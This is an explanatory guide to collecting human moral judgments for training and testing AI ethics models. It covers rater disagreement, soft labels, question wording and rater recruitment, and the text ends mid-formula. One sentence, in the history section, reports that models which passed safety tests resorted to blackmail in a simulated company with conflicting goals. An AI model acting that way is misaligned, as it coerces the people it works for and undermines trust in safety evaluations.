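# Collecting human moral judgments to calibrate an AI ethics model, and handling disagreement among raters

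## What moral-judgment labels are and what a model learns from them

A moral-judgment label records a person's answer when asked whether an action is right or wrong. The people who answer are called raters, and they may be crowd workers, staff, volunteers or experts. Each label is for one item, which is a short scenario and the question about it. Researchers collect thousands, sometimes millions, of labels to build or check ethics models. An ethics model is a model, or part of one, that outputs a moral judgment of an action described in ordinary language.

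A model learns from moral-judgment labels much as computers learned to tell cats from dogs. The builder supplies many examples labeled with the right answer, and the model finds the pattern. But moral questions often have no agreed answer. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three raters said which action was morally preferable in each of 100 everyday dilemmas. Any two raters chose the same action only 65 to 69 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent by chance. Carelessness doesn't explain this well, because the same raters agreed almost perfectly about what would be best for the person in the story.

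### One dilemma from start to finish

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) is a collection of anecdotes from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In a typical item, the narrator opens the door to a salesman, says "Sorry, not interested" and closes it before the man can speak. A friend thinks this was rude, but the narrator thinks it saved both the narrator and the salesman time. Seven forum members voted on who was in the wrong, and all seven cleared the narrator.

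A unanimous item doesn't help explain disagreement, so the numbers from here on are invented. Suppose a builder reduces the story to one question, "Is it wrong to close the door on a salesman before he has spoken?", and asks ten raters. Seven answer "not wrong" and three answer "wrong".

If the builder records only the majority label, "not wrong", the three dissenting answers are lost. The label counts, 7 and 3, preserve them, and dividing by ten gives the soft label, 0.7 and 0.3. A per-rater record also stores who gave each answer, under a stable anonymous identifier. It shows that rater 4 said "wrong", so somebody can check later whether rater 4 also objects to ignoring a friend's phone call. The counts can be computed from the per-rater record, and the majority label from the counts, but neither calculation can be reversed. A useful summary is the consensus level, the share of raters who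 gave the most common answer, here 0.7. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) gives this number for every dilemma in a dataset from the same kind of forum post. With two possible answers, it ranges from 0.5, an even split, to 1.0.

During training, the model takes the text and outputs a probability *p* for "not wrong", and the training procedure adjusts the model to reduce a penalty. With the majority label, the usual penalty is −log *p*, which keeps falling as *p* approaches 1, so training pushes the model toward certainty. With the soft label, which comes from the same ten raters' answers, the penalty is −(0.7 log *p* + 0.3 log(1 − *p*)), which is lowest at *p* = 0.7. In practice, the model trains on thousands of items and has to generalise from them, because users will ask about cases that no rater saw.

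To test a model, the builder holds back some items and compares the model's answers with the raters'. If one model gives "not wrong" a probability of 0.55 on the salesman item and another gives it 0.99, both are correct when scored against the majority label. But 0.70 of the raters chose "not wrong", so the first model is off by 0.15 and the second by 0.29 when scored against the shares.

If a user asks about a charity collector at the door, the model might answer "It's fine," or it might answer that most people would see nothing wrong but a fair number would find it rude. A builder who kept only majority labels has no data for training or checking the second answer.

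### Three uses for the same labels

The salesman item could help train a dedicated ethics model. The best-known one is Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021).

Moral judgments could also help to adjust a general language model, the kind behind a chatbot. The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare two replies and training moves the model toward the kind they prefer. Raters' preferences reflect moral judgment along with everything else they care about, such as accuracy and tone, so a preference for one reply over another is a much less clear moral label than a plain "wrong".

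Or the item could be used to test either kind of model. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of several chat models with those of human raters on 500 moral items, with three raters per item. Three leading models of 2025 matched the majority label on 88 to 89 percent of items. The researchers treat that label as a "pragmatic comparison point" and state that it is not moral truth. When raters or models called an everyday action wrong, they also picked the principles at stake from a list of ten, including harm, promise-keeping and respect. The overlap between a model's choices and a rater's (the number of principles both picked, divided by the number either picked) averaged 0.35.

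Machidon and colleagues take this as evidence that models reach human verdicts on different grounds. That evidence is limited by the raters' low overlap with one another, which was only 0.42. A model's reasons differed from a given rater's not much more than another rater's did. The overlap of 0.69 among the three leading models is more surprising, because it means they mostly gave the same reasons, while people who agree on a verdict often have different ones.

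The raters in that study agreed with one another 88 percent of the time, compared with 65 to 69 percent in *Moral Safety in LLMs*. Much of the gap is probably due to the choice of items, since Machidon and colleagues deliberately kept short, clear cases. Anyone reading a high agreement score should look first at how the builder picked the items.

### What people think and what is right

Jiang and colleagues distinguish descriptive judgments, such as "People think abandoning babies is bad," from normative ones, such as "Abandoning babies is bad." Asking people can settle only the descriptive judgment. They warn that social scientists also use "normative" for whatever most people in a population do. A behavior can be normative in that sense without being morally right. For example, smoking in enclosed spaces was once normal in much of the world, even though it harmed people.

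A model trained on moral-judgment labels learns to describe the judgments of the people who supplied them. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that training on pairs of a situation *s* and a judgment *j* fits a distribution *p*(*j* | *s*), the probability of each judgment given the situation. At best, this distribution resembles the result of polling the population that supplied the labels. In Delphi's case, that population was mainly educated, white crowd workers in the United States, as Jiang, Hwang and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*.

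Talat and colleagues go further and argue that a model that gives moral judgments is prescribing, whatever its makers call it, because a moral judgment is a claim about how things ought to be. Jiang and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper by comparing their work to opinion surveys such as the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them. They write that the claim that everyone should abide by the majority's opinion "requires additional arguments", which they do not offer.

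Both sides have a point, and much of their disagreement is about how the output reads. The World Values Survey reports its results by country or region. Delphi answered "ignoring a phone call from my friend" with "It's rude", without naming a population or giving a percentage, so few people would read that as a survey result. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) make the related complaint that presenting Delphi as a future source of moral judgment blurred the line between description and prescription.

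Jiang and colleagues sketch an additional argument that a believer in objective moral truth could use. When many people guess the number of marbles in a jar, their average tends to be closer to the truth than a single guess, and perhaps moral judgments average out in the same way. But averaging only removes errors that point in different directions, so if a whole population shares a prejudice, a bigger sample just measures the prejudice more precisely. Talat and colleagues reject averaging altogether, arguing that moral norms take shape through debate and dissent, which a snapshot of current opinion leaves out. Another kind of argument, the kind John Rawls made in 1951, would start from the raters and show that they were in a good position to judge.

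### Two senses of "calibrate"

People who talk about calibrating an ethics model can mean two quite different things.

In machine learning, a model is calibrated if about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. This definition requires right answers, so where people are divided over a moral item, a builder can aim instead for distributional calibration, in which the model gives "not wrong" a probability of 0.7 when 70 percent of people would say so. Models often need a correction to achieve this. Lourie and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, which reduces a model's overconfidence by dividing its raw scores by a single constant before turning them into probabilities. They also point out that a probability of 0.5 is still ambiguous after this correction, since it might mean that people split evenly or that they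 all agree and the model can't predict which answer they give.

In the other sense, calibrating a model means steering it. The builder picks a stance, perhaps utilitarianism or the values of a particular community, and moves the model's judgments toward it. Jiang and colleagues did this on a small scale when they retrained Delphi on 100 examples for each of several moral theories.

The two aims can conflict. A hotel chain might want its assistant to hold that people always owe a caller a polite hearing. Once steered toward that view, the model should call the closed door "wrong" with high confidence. Only three of the ten invented raters agreed with that judgment, so the model is badly calibrated in the first sense, even though it is calibrated in the second because it judges as its owner intended.

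### From Rawls to the chat models

The idea of working out an ethics from many individual judgments predates AI ethics models. Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) was his first published article, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* traces it to his doctoral dissertation of the year before. Rawls wanted to know whether there is a reasonable method for deciding between people whose interests conflict. He took inductive logic as his example, where philosophers study how sensible people weigh evidence and try to state the rules they follow.

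Rawls first defines a competent moral judge as someone who has at least normal intelligence, knows the facts of the case, keeps an open mind, watches for their own biases, and can imagine each party's interests as if those interests were their own. He does not define competence by the verdicts a judge gives. He wants to argue that a principle is reasonable partly because competent judges seem to follow it, and that argument would be circular if following the principle were what made them competent.

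Only some of these people's judgments count as "considered." The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the outcome. The case must involve a real conflict of interests, not a hypothetical one, and the judge must have looked into the facts and given everyone concerned a fair chance to speak. The judge must feel certain of the judgment and must not have reached it by consciously applying a theory. The judgment must also be stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases the same way.

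The philosopher tries to extract from these judgments an "explication", a set of principles that any competent person could apply to the same cases to reach the same verdicts. Rawls calls this an empirical inquiry, but he thinks fitting the considered judgments is only the first of four reasons to accept a principle. People should also come to accept the principle after open discussion, and it should help resolve current disputes. Lastly, it should sometimes override the judgments themselves, when people see the conflict and decide on reflection that their verdict was mistaken.

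The large crowd datasets arrived about seventy years later. The results of the Moral Machine, an online collection of dilemmas about self-driving cars, came out in 2018. ETHICS, a benchmark of mostly clear-cut cases, and *Scruples* followed in 2020, and Delphi in 2021. These are now historical systems, built around language models far weaker than today's. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as Rawls's procedure carried out at scale, but the resemblance is loose. Nobody screened the raters for competence in Rawls's sense. Many of the items are hypothetical or tell only one side of a story. The result is a trained network, whereas Rawls asked for principles in plain language that people could argue about. Most importantly, his stability condition excludes every case on which competent judges disagree, because he saw no ground for confidence in a verdict that competent people dispute. His procedure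 therefore offers no guidance on how to handle a seven-to-three split.

Attention has since moved to general chat models, and human labels are now used largely to test them. A good score on such a test does not establish how a model will act. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which models that did well on ordinary safety and judgment tests resorted to blackmail when a simulated company gave them conflicting goals. They also report that larger models, given the Moral Machine's dilemmas, come close to people's aggregate preferences but apply them almost without exception, whereas the human answers expressed degrees of preference.

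## Writing the dilemmas and the question put to raters

Before the ten imaginary raters saw the salesman item, its builder made several choices that each changed what "not wrong" could mean. The builder cut a forum post down to one sentence, left out the friend who found the narrator rude, and allowed only two answers.

### Where the items come from

Many entries in the Commonsense Norm Bank, the collection of judgments behind Delphi, are short actions like "closing the door on a salesman before he has spoken." Raters can judge a short action in seconds, so a builder can cover many situations cheaply. But each rater has to imagine the rest of the scene. One may picture a pushy man on his third visit, and another a nervous teenager on his first day.

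Real anecdotes supply those details, along with conflicts that researchers would be unlikely to invent. Lourie and colleagues found that many of these anecdotes naturally divide readers. But the narrator chooses which details to include and usually has a stake in the verdict.

A builder who invents a vignette controls every fact in it and can change one at a time. Very small changes can matter. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) includes a pair of items that differ by one letter, in which a man cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him" or "to shave him". Changing another item from copying a classmate's answer sheet on an exam to copying the classmate's notes about the exam raised people's mean rating from −2.24 to −1.27, where lower is worse. But invented items cover only what their writers think of, and a story written to illustrate a wrong tends to make the wrong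 obvious.

### Keeping only the clear cases

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) tests whether language models know basic, widely shared moral judgments. Its benchmark, ETHICS, has more than 130,000 examples on justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality. The commonsense part is closest to the salesman item. For its roughly 10,000 short scenarios, crowd workers wrote pairs of similarly worded first-person stories, one in which the narrator did something clearly wrong "according to common everyday, ordinary moral standards" and one in which the narrator did nothing wrong. The researchers told the workers to avoid giveaway words such as "punched" and "steal", and to imagine their relatives reading the stories and agreeing with them. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

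Five other workers then relabeled each story, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. They used the same rule for justice and duty. For virtue, they kept a character trait only if all three raters agreed on whether it fit the story. For well-being, raters ranked scenarios by pleasantness, and the researchers required a majority of seven raters to agree.

The commonsense part also has about 11,000 longer stories from a forum where users vote on who was in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues kept posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95 percent agreement, and dropped highly political or sexual ones. They counted upvotes on comments as votes. People who upvote a comment have already read somebody else's verdict, so 100 upvotes are weaker evidence than 100 separate judgments. This makes the 95 percent threshold less strict than it sounds next to four out of five.

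Selecting clear cases suits the benchmark's purpose. A model that labels "I kicked my dog" as acceptable is flawed, whatever one thinks about euthanasia. The researchers assume that each text contains everything relevant, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong even though the narrator might be a firefighter. They also state that nobody should use ETHICS for moral dilemmas or for cases on which people substantially disagree.

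The filter obviously removes contested items, but it doesn't remove all of them. Suppose 70 percent of people would clear the man who closed the door. The chance that at least four of five randomly chosen raters give the same answer is

0.7⁵ + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.3⁵ + 5(0.3⁴)(0.7) ≈ 0.56.

So the salesman item would probably pass as clear-cut. An item that divides the population equally still passes 37.5 percent of the time, and it then appears in the dataset as no more disputed than an item about kicking a dog. If the four raters must also match the writer's intended answer, an equally divided item passes about 19 percent of the time. Five raters can weed out badly written items, but they are too few to establish a consensus.

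Nobody can now check how many contested items ETHICS lost or kept this way, because the researchers did not save the raw data. But they set aside about 1,000 long stories on which each side got between 40 and 60 percent of the forum's vote. The confidence of the models they trained in 2020 separated these from the clear stories little better than chance.

Agreement also depends on who is asked. The writers and raters came from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. When ten English-speaking workers in India relabeled each short test item, their majority matched the original label 93.9 percent of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings. This result is reassuring about the items that passed the filter, but it doesn't show how the two groups would compare on the items the filter removed.

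*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) used a stricter filter. The researchers set the rule before collecting any answers so they couldn't loosen it later to keep items they liked. Four of five raters had to choose the intended better option in each pair, and four of five had to agree on whether the choice was a moral one, as opposed to a matter of prudence, etiquette, taste or good evidence. The researchers dropped any pair that three or more raters flagged as unclear.

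A builder who wants a model to report disagreement has to keep the items that divide raters. *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) covers 21,977 scenarios, each shown with an image and rated by three people from 1 to 5. It keeps the items with widely scattered ratings and reports an average standard deviation of 0.68 points.

### One dilemma in several formats

The answers on offer limit what a rater can express. The table puts the salesman story into seven formats.

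| Format | Question to the rater | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Was it wrong to close the door? | How wrong it was, and any hesitation |
| Rating scale | How acceptable was it, from 1 to 5? | Whether a 3 means "neutral" or "torn" |
| Two actions | Should the narrator close the door or hear the man out? | Whether both would be fine |
| "Nobody is wrong" | Who was in the wrong: the narrator, the salesman, both or nobody? | How serious the wrong was |
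| "Need more information" | Was it wrong, or do you need to know more? | Which way an undecided rater leans |
| Free text | Was it wrong, and why? | Nothing, but someone must sort the reasons before counting them |
| Guess about others | How many people would agree that it was wrong? | The rater's own view |

A yes-or-no question can group unclear cases with one of the two answers. In the commonsense part of ETHICS, a model has to predict whether the narrator *clearly* should not have acted as they did, so the other label covers harmless acts, admirable acts and acts that left people unsure.

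A rating scale captures degrees of moral acceptability. Park and colleagues asked, "How morally acceptable is this action in this context?" and used the mean of the three ratings as the correct answer. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same mean as three 3s, so a builder who stores only the mean can't tell whether the raters disagreed or all chose 3.

When the question is a choice between two actions, the builder also has to decide how to describe them. The annotation sheet for *Moral Safety in LLMs* listed each option with its negative consequence. This gives raters the same facts to weigh, but it also directs their attention to those facts over others. If the sheet listed ten wasted minutes as the consequence of hearing the salesman out, but didn't mention that he might feel insulted by a closed door, more raters would probably close it.

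The "Nobody is wrong" option matters most for stories with two parties, because without it a vote that clears the narrator might mean that the other party was at fault. The "Need more information" option separates doubt about the facts from doubt about the morals, which a forced yes or no mixes together. Some raters will also use it to avoid a hard question, so it works best with a follow-up question about what they need to know.

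Asking raters to explain their answers in free text can reveal who misread the item. In *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (2023), five people judged each combination of an image and an action as morally appropriate, inappropriate or physically impossible, and explained why. Another worker then reviewed the explanations, and the researchers discarded answers with implausible explanations. For example, they would exclude a rater who approved of reading while driving because "reading a book is always great", since that rater probably overlooked the car. But a reviewer could mistake an unusual moral view for carelessness, and the filter would then remove disagreement that a builder may want to record.

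The last row of the table comes from Social Chemistry, a collection of everyday rules of thumb that forms part of the Norm Bank. Its raters estimated what portion of people would agree with a rule. Even one rater's answer gives some idea of how contested a rule is, but it is a guess, and people tend to overestimate how many others share their views (the false-consensus effect). A builder can use these guesses to find items worth showing to more raters, but shouldn't treat them as the actual shares of people who agree.

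Some datasets contain raters' guesses about other people's views without being described that way. Hendrycks and colleagues told workers to rank scenarios by pleasantness from the perspective of a typical American, leaving out their personal opinions. High agreement in these rankings shows that the workers have similar ideas about what a typical American finds pleasant.

### How the instructions change the labels

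Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that a builder must choose between asking raters for their own views (descriptive annotation) and having them apply a written guideline (prescriptive annotation). To show the difference, they gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 raters. They picked posts on which earlier raters had split two to one, a convenient way to find divisive items.

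One group answered, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another group, given detailed guidelines, answered, "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" A control group answered the second question with only a short definition. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
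|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group is the most instructive because many builders write instructions of about the length it received. Its members were told that there were criteria and read a definition, but they still disagreed as much as the people giving their own opinions. Builders who write such instructions may believe they are enforcing a standard when they are collecting personal opinions.

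The 93.7 percent means that people can apply a rule they may not share, not that the guidelines changed anyone's mind about what is hateful. This is useful for the hotel chain that wants its assistant to hold that every caller deserves a polite hearing. The chain can write that down as a guideline, treat each disagreement as a rater's mistake or a gap in the guideline, and fix it. Anyone can read the guideline and object to it. This takes considerable work because raters need training and no guideline covers every case.

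A builder who wants raters' own views can't treat disagreement as a mistake, so they can't use agreement to measure quality. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion on one item takes dozens or even hundreds of raters. A builder who doesn't decide whether raters should give their own views or apply a set rule gets labels that reflect neither a consistent rule nor a proper sample of opinion.

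Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested a different change of wording. A builder who thinks "Was this rude?" is too subjective might instead ask whether the narrator interrupted, raised his voice or shut the door abruptly, and label the act rude if any answer is yes. Logically, this should give the same result as asking whether the narrator broke a rule against those three things.

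The researchers made up four such rules for clothing, school meals, pets in an apartment building and online comments. Each rule banned three features. The pet code, for instance, excluded dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. Some raters saw a photo of a dog and said whether each feature was present, without knowing about the code. Others read the code, said whether the dog violated it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Each setting had 2,000 photos or comments, with 20 raters per item for each version of the question. A total of 3,373 people took part.

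In all four settings, people were less likely to find a violation when asked directly. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. 37.8 percent of the meal photos got significantly different labels under the two questions. The figure was 63 percent among meal photos where at least a fifth of the raters disagreed with the majority about the features.

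Some of the gap might arise because three separate questions give a rater three chances to say yes. But people who knew they were judging a violation also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. When the researchers told another group what the features were for, for example that the dogs should suit small indoor spaces, the answers still differed from direct judgments, so missing context doesn't explain the gap either. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone.

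The difference carried over to trained models. Models that learned from the feature answers found too many violations, and their loss of accuracy was comparable to scrambling 20 to 40 percent of the labels. The experiment used simple rules and no dilemmas, so the size of the gap may not transfer to ethics models. Its direction is still a reason for caution about calculating moral verdicts from a checklist.

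Balagopalan and colleagues add that both of Röttger's questions are factual. Raters judge whether a post is hateful or meets a definition, not whether it breaks a platform's rules. A similar distinction applies to moral items, since a person can sensibly answer yes to "Is this rude?" and no to "Should he have done something else?"

Screen layout can also shift answers when the wording stays the same. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 raters to five layouts for judging the same 3,000 tweets. When questions about hate speech and offensive language shared a screen, raters marked 26.8 percent of tweets as hate speech. When raters judged all their tweets for hate speech before judging any for offensive language, they marked 33.5 percent. Models trained on the five sets of answers made different predictions, though their overall accuracy varied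 by only a few points. The tweets were not moral dilemmas, but survey researchers have long found that opinion questions are more sensitive to wording and order than factual ones.

In *MM-SCALE*, a model predicted a rating for each scenario, and the interface asked raters to confirm any answer that differed from the prediction by at least a point. The model could not overwrite anyone's rating, but only these raters had to reconsider, which could pull the labels toward the model's predictions. Prompting raters at random would be a better way to get them to double-check their work.

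### Facts the item leaves out

Two raters can give the same verdict on a case and still disagree about where that verdict would change. May, Flek and Welch (2024) show a way to detect this in *A Perspectivist Corpus of Numbers in Social Judgements*. They took 898 statements from the Norm Bank that contained a number and asked 30 raters to replace the number with the range over which the given verdict holds. Each statement got three to six answers, about 3,000 in all.

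One statement is about whether Mike may offer a seller $1,500 less than a car is worth, and the verdict is "It's not okay." One rater gave a range of $1,000 to $2,000 for the discount, and another gave $1,000 and up. Another statement is about buying alcohol for a 25-year-old brother, and the verdict is that this is ethical. One rater put the brother's minimum age at 18, and another put it at 20. A yes-or-no question about the original statements would not have revealed these disagreements.

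May and colleagues measured the overlap between two ranges by dividing the part they share by the total they cover. The average overlap was 0.39, and the middle half of the values ran from 0.12 to 0.83. Some of the mismatch is not moral disagreement. For people's ages, some raters entered 80 or 100 as the top of the range and others entered infinity, though they surely meant the same thing. In 16 percent of answers, raters declined to give a range and entered a code instead. The researchers count these answers as disagreement with the verdict, but the instructions told raters to use the same code when the number could not be changed.

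The car example also omits the car's price, which most people would want to know. Taking $1,500 off a $3,000 car is different from taking it off a $60,000 one. May and colleagues suggest adding such details, but warn that a stated price may anchor the raters' numbers. To address this, a builder can write several versions with different prices and give each rater only one.

Raters in *MM-SCALE* reported judging mostly from the text alone for only 4,027 of the 21,977 scenarios. For the rest, they relied on the image or on both. Accepting an opened bottle of water from a stranger sounds risky when described in text, but raters judged it neutral when the picture showed an overheated person and a concerned older adult in a public place. Park and colleagues built the dataset around images, so surroundings would matter less often for ordinary text items. But raters without a picture still imagine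 a setting, and the builder can't see what they imagined.

### Checks to run in a pilot

A small pilot can reveal many of these problems while they are still easy to fix. The simplest check is to ask pilot raters for their reasons and for anything they had to assume. If everyone who calls the closed door wrong has imagined a nervous teenager, the item needs another sentence, and more raters won't help. Raters should also be able to flag an item as unclear. Balagopalan and colleagues used pilots to check whether their instructions made sense and to time the task, then set pay to at least $12 an hour.

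The builder should also try at least two wordings and two layouts, and assign raters to them at random. Not every change matters. Balagopalan and colleagues, for example, found no significant difference between asking whether something violates a rule and asking whether it complies. A pilot needs roughly 730 independent answers per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift like Kern's, from 26.8 to 33.5 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. It needs more if each rater answers many items. If a language model helps to label or screen the items, the builder should test it on the same variations, since *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) treats task design as part of the measuring instrument for models too.

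When an item depends on an amount, an age or a length of time, a few raters can give ranges, as May and colleagues' raters did. If the ranges hardly overlap, the builder should expect the verdict to change when a user mentions a different number. Pairs of near-identical items, such as "shame" and "shave", show whether raters read to the end of the sentence.

Finally, the builder should write down the rule for keeping items, apply it to the pilot answers, and read the items it rejects. If most of them are badly written, the rule is working. If they are good questions on which people differ, the rule would remove that disagreement from the data, and the builder should decide whether the finished model is supposed to represent it. Either way, the raw answers are worth saving, along with the exact prompts and screens that produced them.

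## Choosing raters and checking their reliability

The seven-to-three split on the salesman item reflects the judgments of the ten people who answered it, and ten door-to-door salesmen might have split the other way. So the builder has to choose whose judgments to collect, and then work out which answers came from people who read the question.

### Who can do the rating

Most builders choose among six kinds of rater. The entries below are rough, since a lot depends on how well somebody runs the study.

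| Raters | Cost | Coverage | Consistency | Whose values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Low | People who do paid tasks online | Varies a lot by platform | Their own, after the builder's filters |
| Trained staff or contractors | High | Often a few dozen people | High if they follow a detailed guideline | Largely the employer's |
| Volunteers | Almost nothing per answer | Possibly millions, but only people who are interested | Hard to check | Those of whoever the topic attracts |
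| Online communities | Almost nothing | Members of one forum | Inflated, because members see one another's verdicts | The forum's |
| Representative panel | High | A whole population, on the traits the panel matches | Good if the provider vets its members | Close to the population's |
| Moral philosophers | High | One small profession | No steadier than other people in one test | The profession's |

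Crowd workers sign up on marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) or Prolific. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of AI-assisted labeling, used typical recruitment criteria. It recruited through Prolific and accepted people in the US or UK who spoke English as a first language, had attended at least some college and had approval ratings of 95 to 100 percent. It paid them $12 an hour. These filters probably improve the quality of the work, but a dataset of moral judgments built with them would exclude people who never went to college.

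AI companies have often hired contractors to rate their own models' replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI selected about 40 of them. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model replies, and OpenAI favored those whose answers agreed with its researchers' answers. It then told the contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. In a similar project that year, Anthropic mostly let crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. OpenAI's approach gives more consistent labels, but if a company hires people because they agree with its researchers, their later agreement is weak evidence that the researchers are right.

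The forum behind *Scruples* supplies free verdicts on real conflicts, from members who chose both the forum and the thread.

Moral philosophers are useful for writing items because they are good at noticing missing facts and stating reasons. Their verdicts may not be more reliable than other people's, though. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order in which people read moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as it affected everyone else's.

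Answer quality also depends on the provider. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 preprint, compared 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Companies that recruit their own members supplied better answers than marketplaces that pool respondents from other suppliers. They charged more, but cost the least per answer of acceptable quality. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and employs two of its authors, so an independent replication would be useful.

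### Volunteers and the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill when it can't avoid an accident. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. More than 2.3 million people took part, in ten languages.

Each dilemma shows two outcomes. The car either stays on course or swerves, and each choice saves one group of up to five characters and kills another. The site varies nine factors:

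- humans or pets
- staying on course or swerving
- passengers or pedestrians
- more lives or fewer
- men or women
- young or old
- crossing legally or jaywalking
- fit or less fit
- high or low social status

The site draws 12 of the 13 dilemmas in each session from about 26 million possibilities. It has collected fewer than two decisions per possible dilemma on average, so the data can't give a consensus level for any particular one. Instead, Awad and colleagues estimate how much each factor changes a character's chance of survival, averaged over the other factors. The chance was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones. Preferences for saving humans over animals and more lives over fewer were also strong.

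The researchers then grouped 130 countries by their preferences and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The clusters differ mainly in the strength of each preference. For instance, the preference for saving the young is much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets.

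The researchers did not select visitors to match any country's population, and the number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. Awad and colleagues describe the sample as arguably close to the tech-savvy, online population interested in driverless cars. Only 492,921 people, about a fifth, filled in the optional survey on age, education, income and other characteristics, so the researchers don't know the demographics of most visitors.

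They are somewhat reassured that the clusters resemble cultural groupings found in earlier research, but I would expect even a badly skewed sample to show that resemblance.

 If the site attracts young, online people everywhere, the differences between countries could look right while the estimates for every country were off.

Open recruitment can also let in fraudulent responses. NORC's literature review *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) cites a US beekeeping survey in which only 4 percent of 2,622 responses were legitimate.

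### Recruiting across countries on purpose

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) set quotas instead of waiting for visitors. They recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions, aiming for at least 500 per region and 100 per country. Neither men nor women could exceed 60 percent of a region's raters. The team also wanted at least 15 percent of raters to be 50 or older, but this proved difficult, and in Sub-Saharan Africa only 53 of 530 were. Most of the team works at Google, so the dataset is also an example of how an AI company's researchers chose and instructed raters.

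D3CODE measures how offensive people find online comments. This differs from judging whether an action is wrong, but the dataset is still useful here because the raters also completed a 36-statement questionnaire about their moral values. The questionnaire covers care, equality, proportionality (rewards that match merit), authority, loyalty and purity. Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale. Half the raters received a definition of "extremely offensive", and the rest used their own. Every comment has ratings from at least 24 people, including at least three from each region.

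When Davani and colleagues sorted the raters into six groups by moral values, none of the groups matched a region. Agreement within regions was also low, between 0.09 and 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A builder who recruits 100 people from Brazil should therefore expect a range of views.

All the comments were in English, and only people who reported a high level of English could take part. Davani and colleagues acknowledge that their raters may not represent their regions. Raters could also answer "I do not understand this message", and the researchers left these answers out of most of their analysis. Women chose this option more often than men, people over 50 more often than younger people, and raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania more often than raters elsewhere. The rates were only 2 to 6 percent, so the study lost little data, but discarding such answers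 can undo some of the balance that the quotas created.

A representative panel tries to match a population on several traits at once. Davani and colleagues cite Pei and Jurgens (2023), who recruited American raters to match the country by sex, age and race, and found that raters' backgrounds affected their judgments. If some groups are still too small, a builder can give their answers more weight.

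### Checking whether raters are paying attention

A qualification test screens candidates before the real work starts by giving them a few items with known answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* used four items on which earlier raters had agreed strongly. This works well when the items test whether someone understood the task. If they are moral questions, the test selects people who share the majority's views.

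Attention checks come during the work and should have answers that nobody could dispute on moral grounds. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Two of the 60 questions in each session were attention checks, in which the transplant would shorten one patient's life. The researchers threw out any session in which the participant failed either check.

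Davani and colleagues were stricter. They mixed five plainly inoffensive comments into each rater's 40 and removed anyone who misjudged even one. If careful raters slip on 2 percent of easy questions, this rule would remove about 10 percent of them (1 − 0.98⁵). Allowing one mistake would reduce that to less than 1 percent.

The builder can also repeat a few items later, with the options reordered, to see whether people give the same answer. Very fast answers are another warning sign. After collecting the data, many builders calculate a reliability score for each rater from the answers themselves.

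### How a reliability score can remove a careful rater

One popular score comes from MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), which Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013. It assumes that every item has one right answer. Each rater either gives that answer, with probability θ, or "spams", which means picking an answer without regard to the item. The probability that a rater gives answer *a* when the right answer is *t* is

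P(*a* | *t*) = θ · [*a* = *t*] + (1 − θ) · ζ(*a*),

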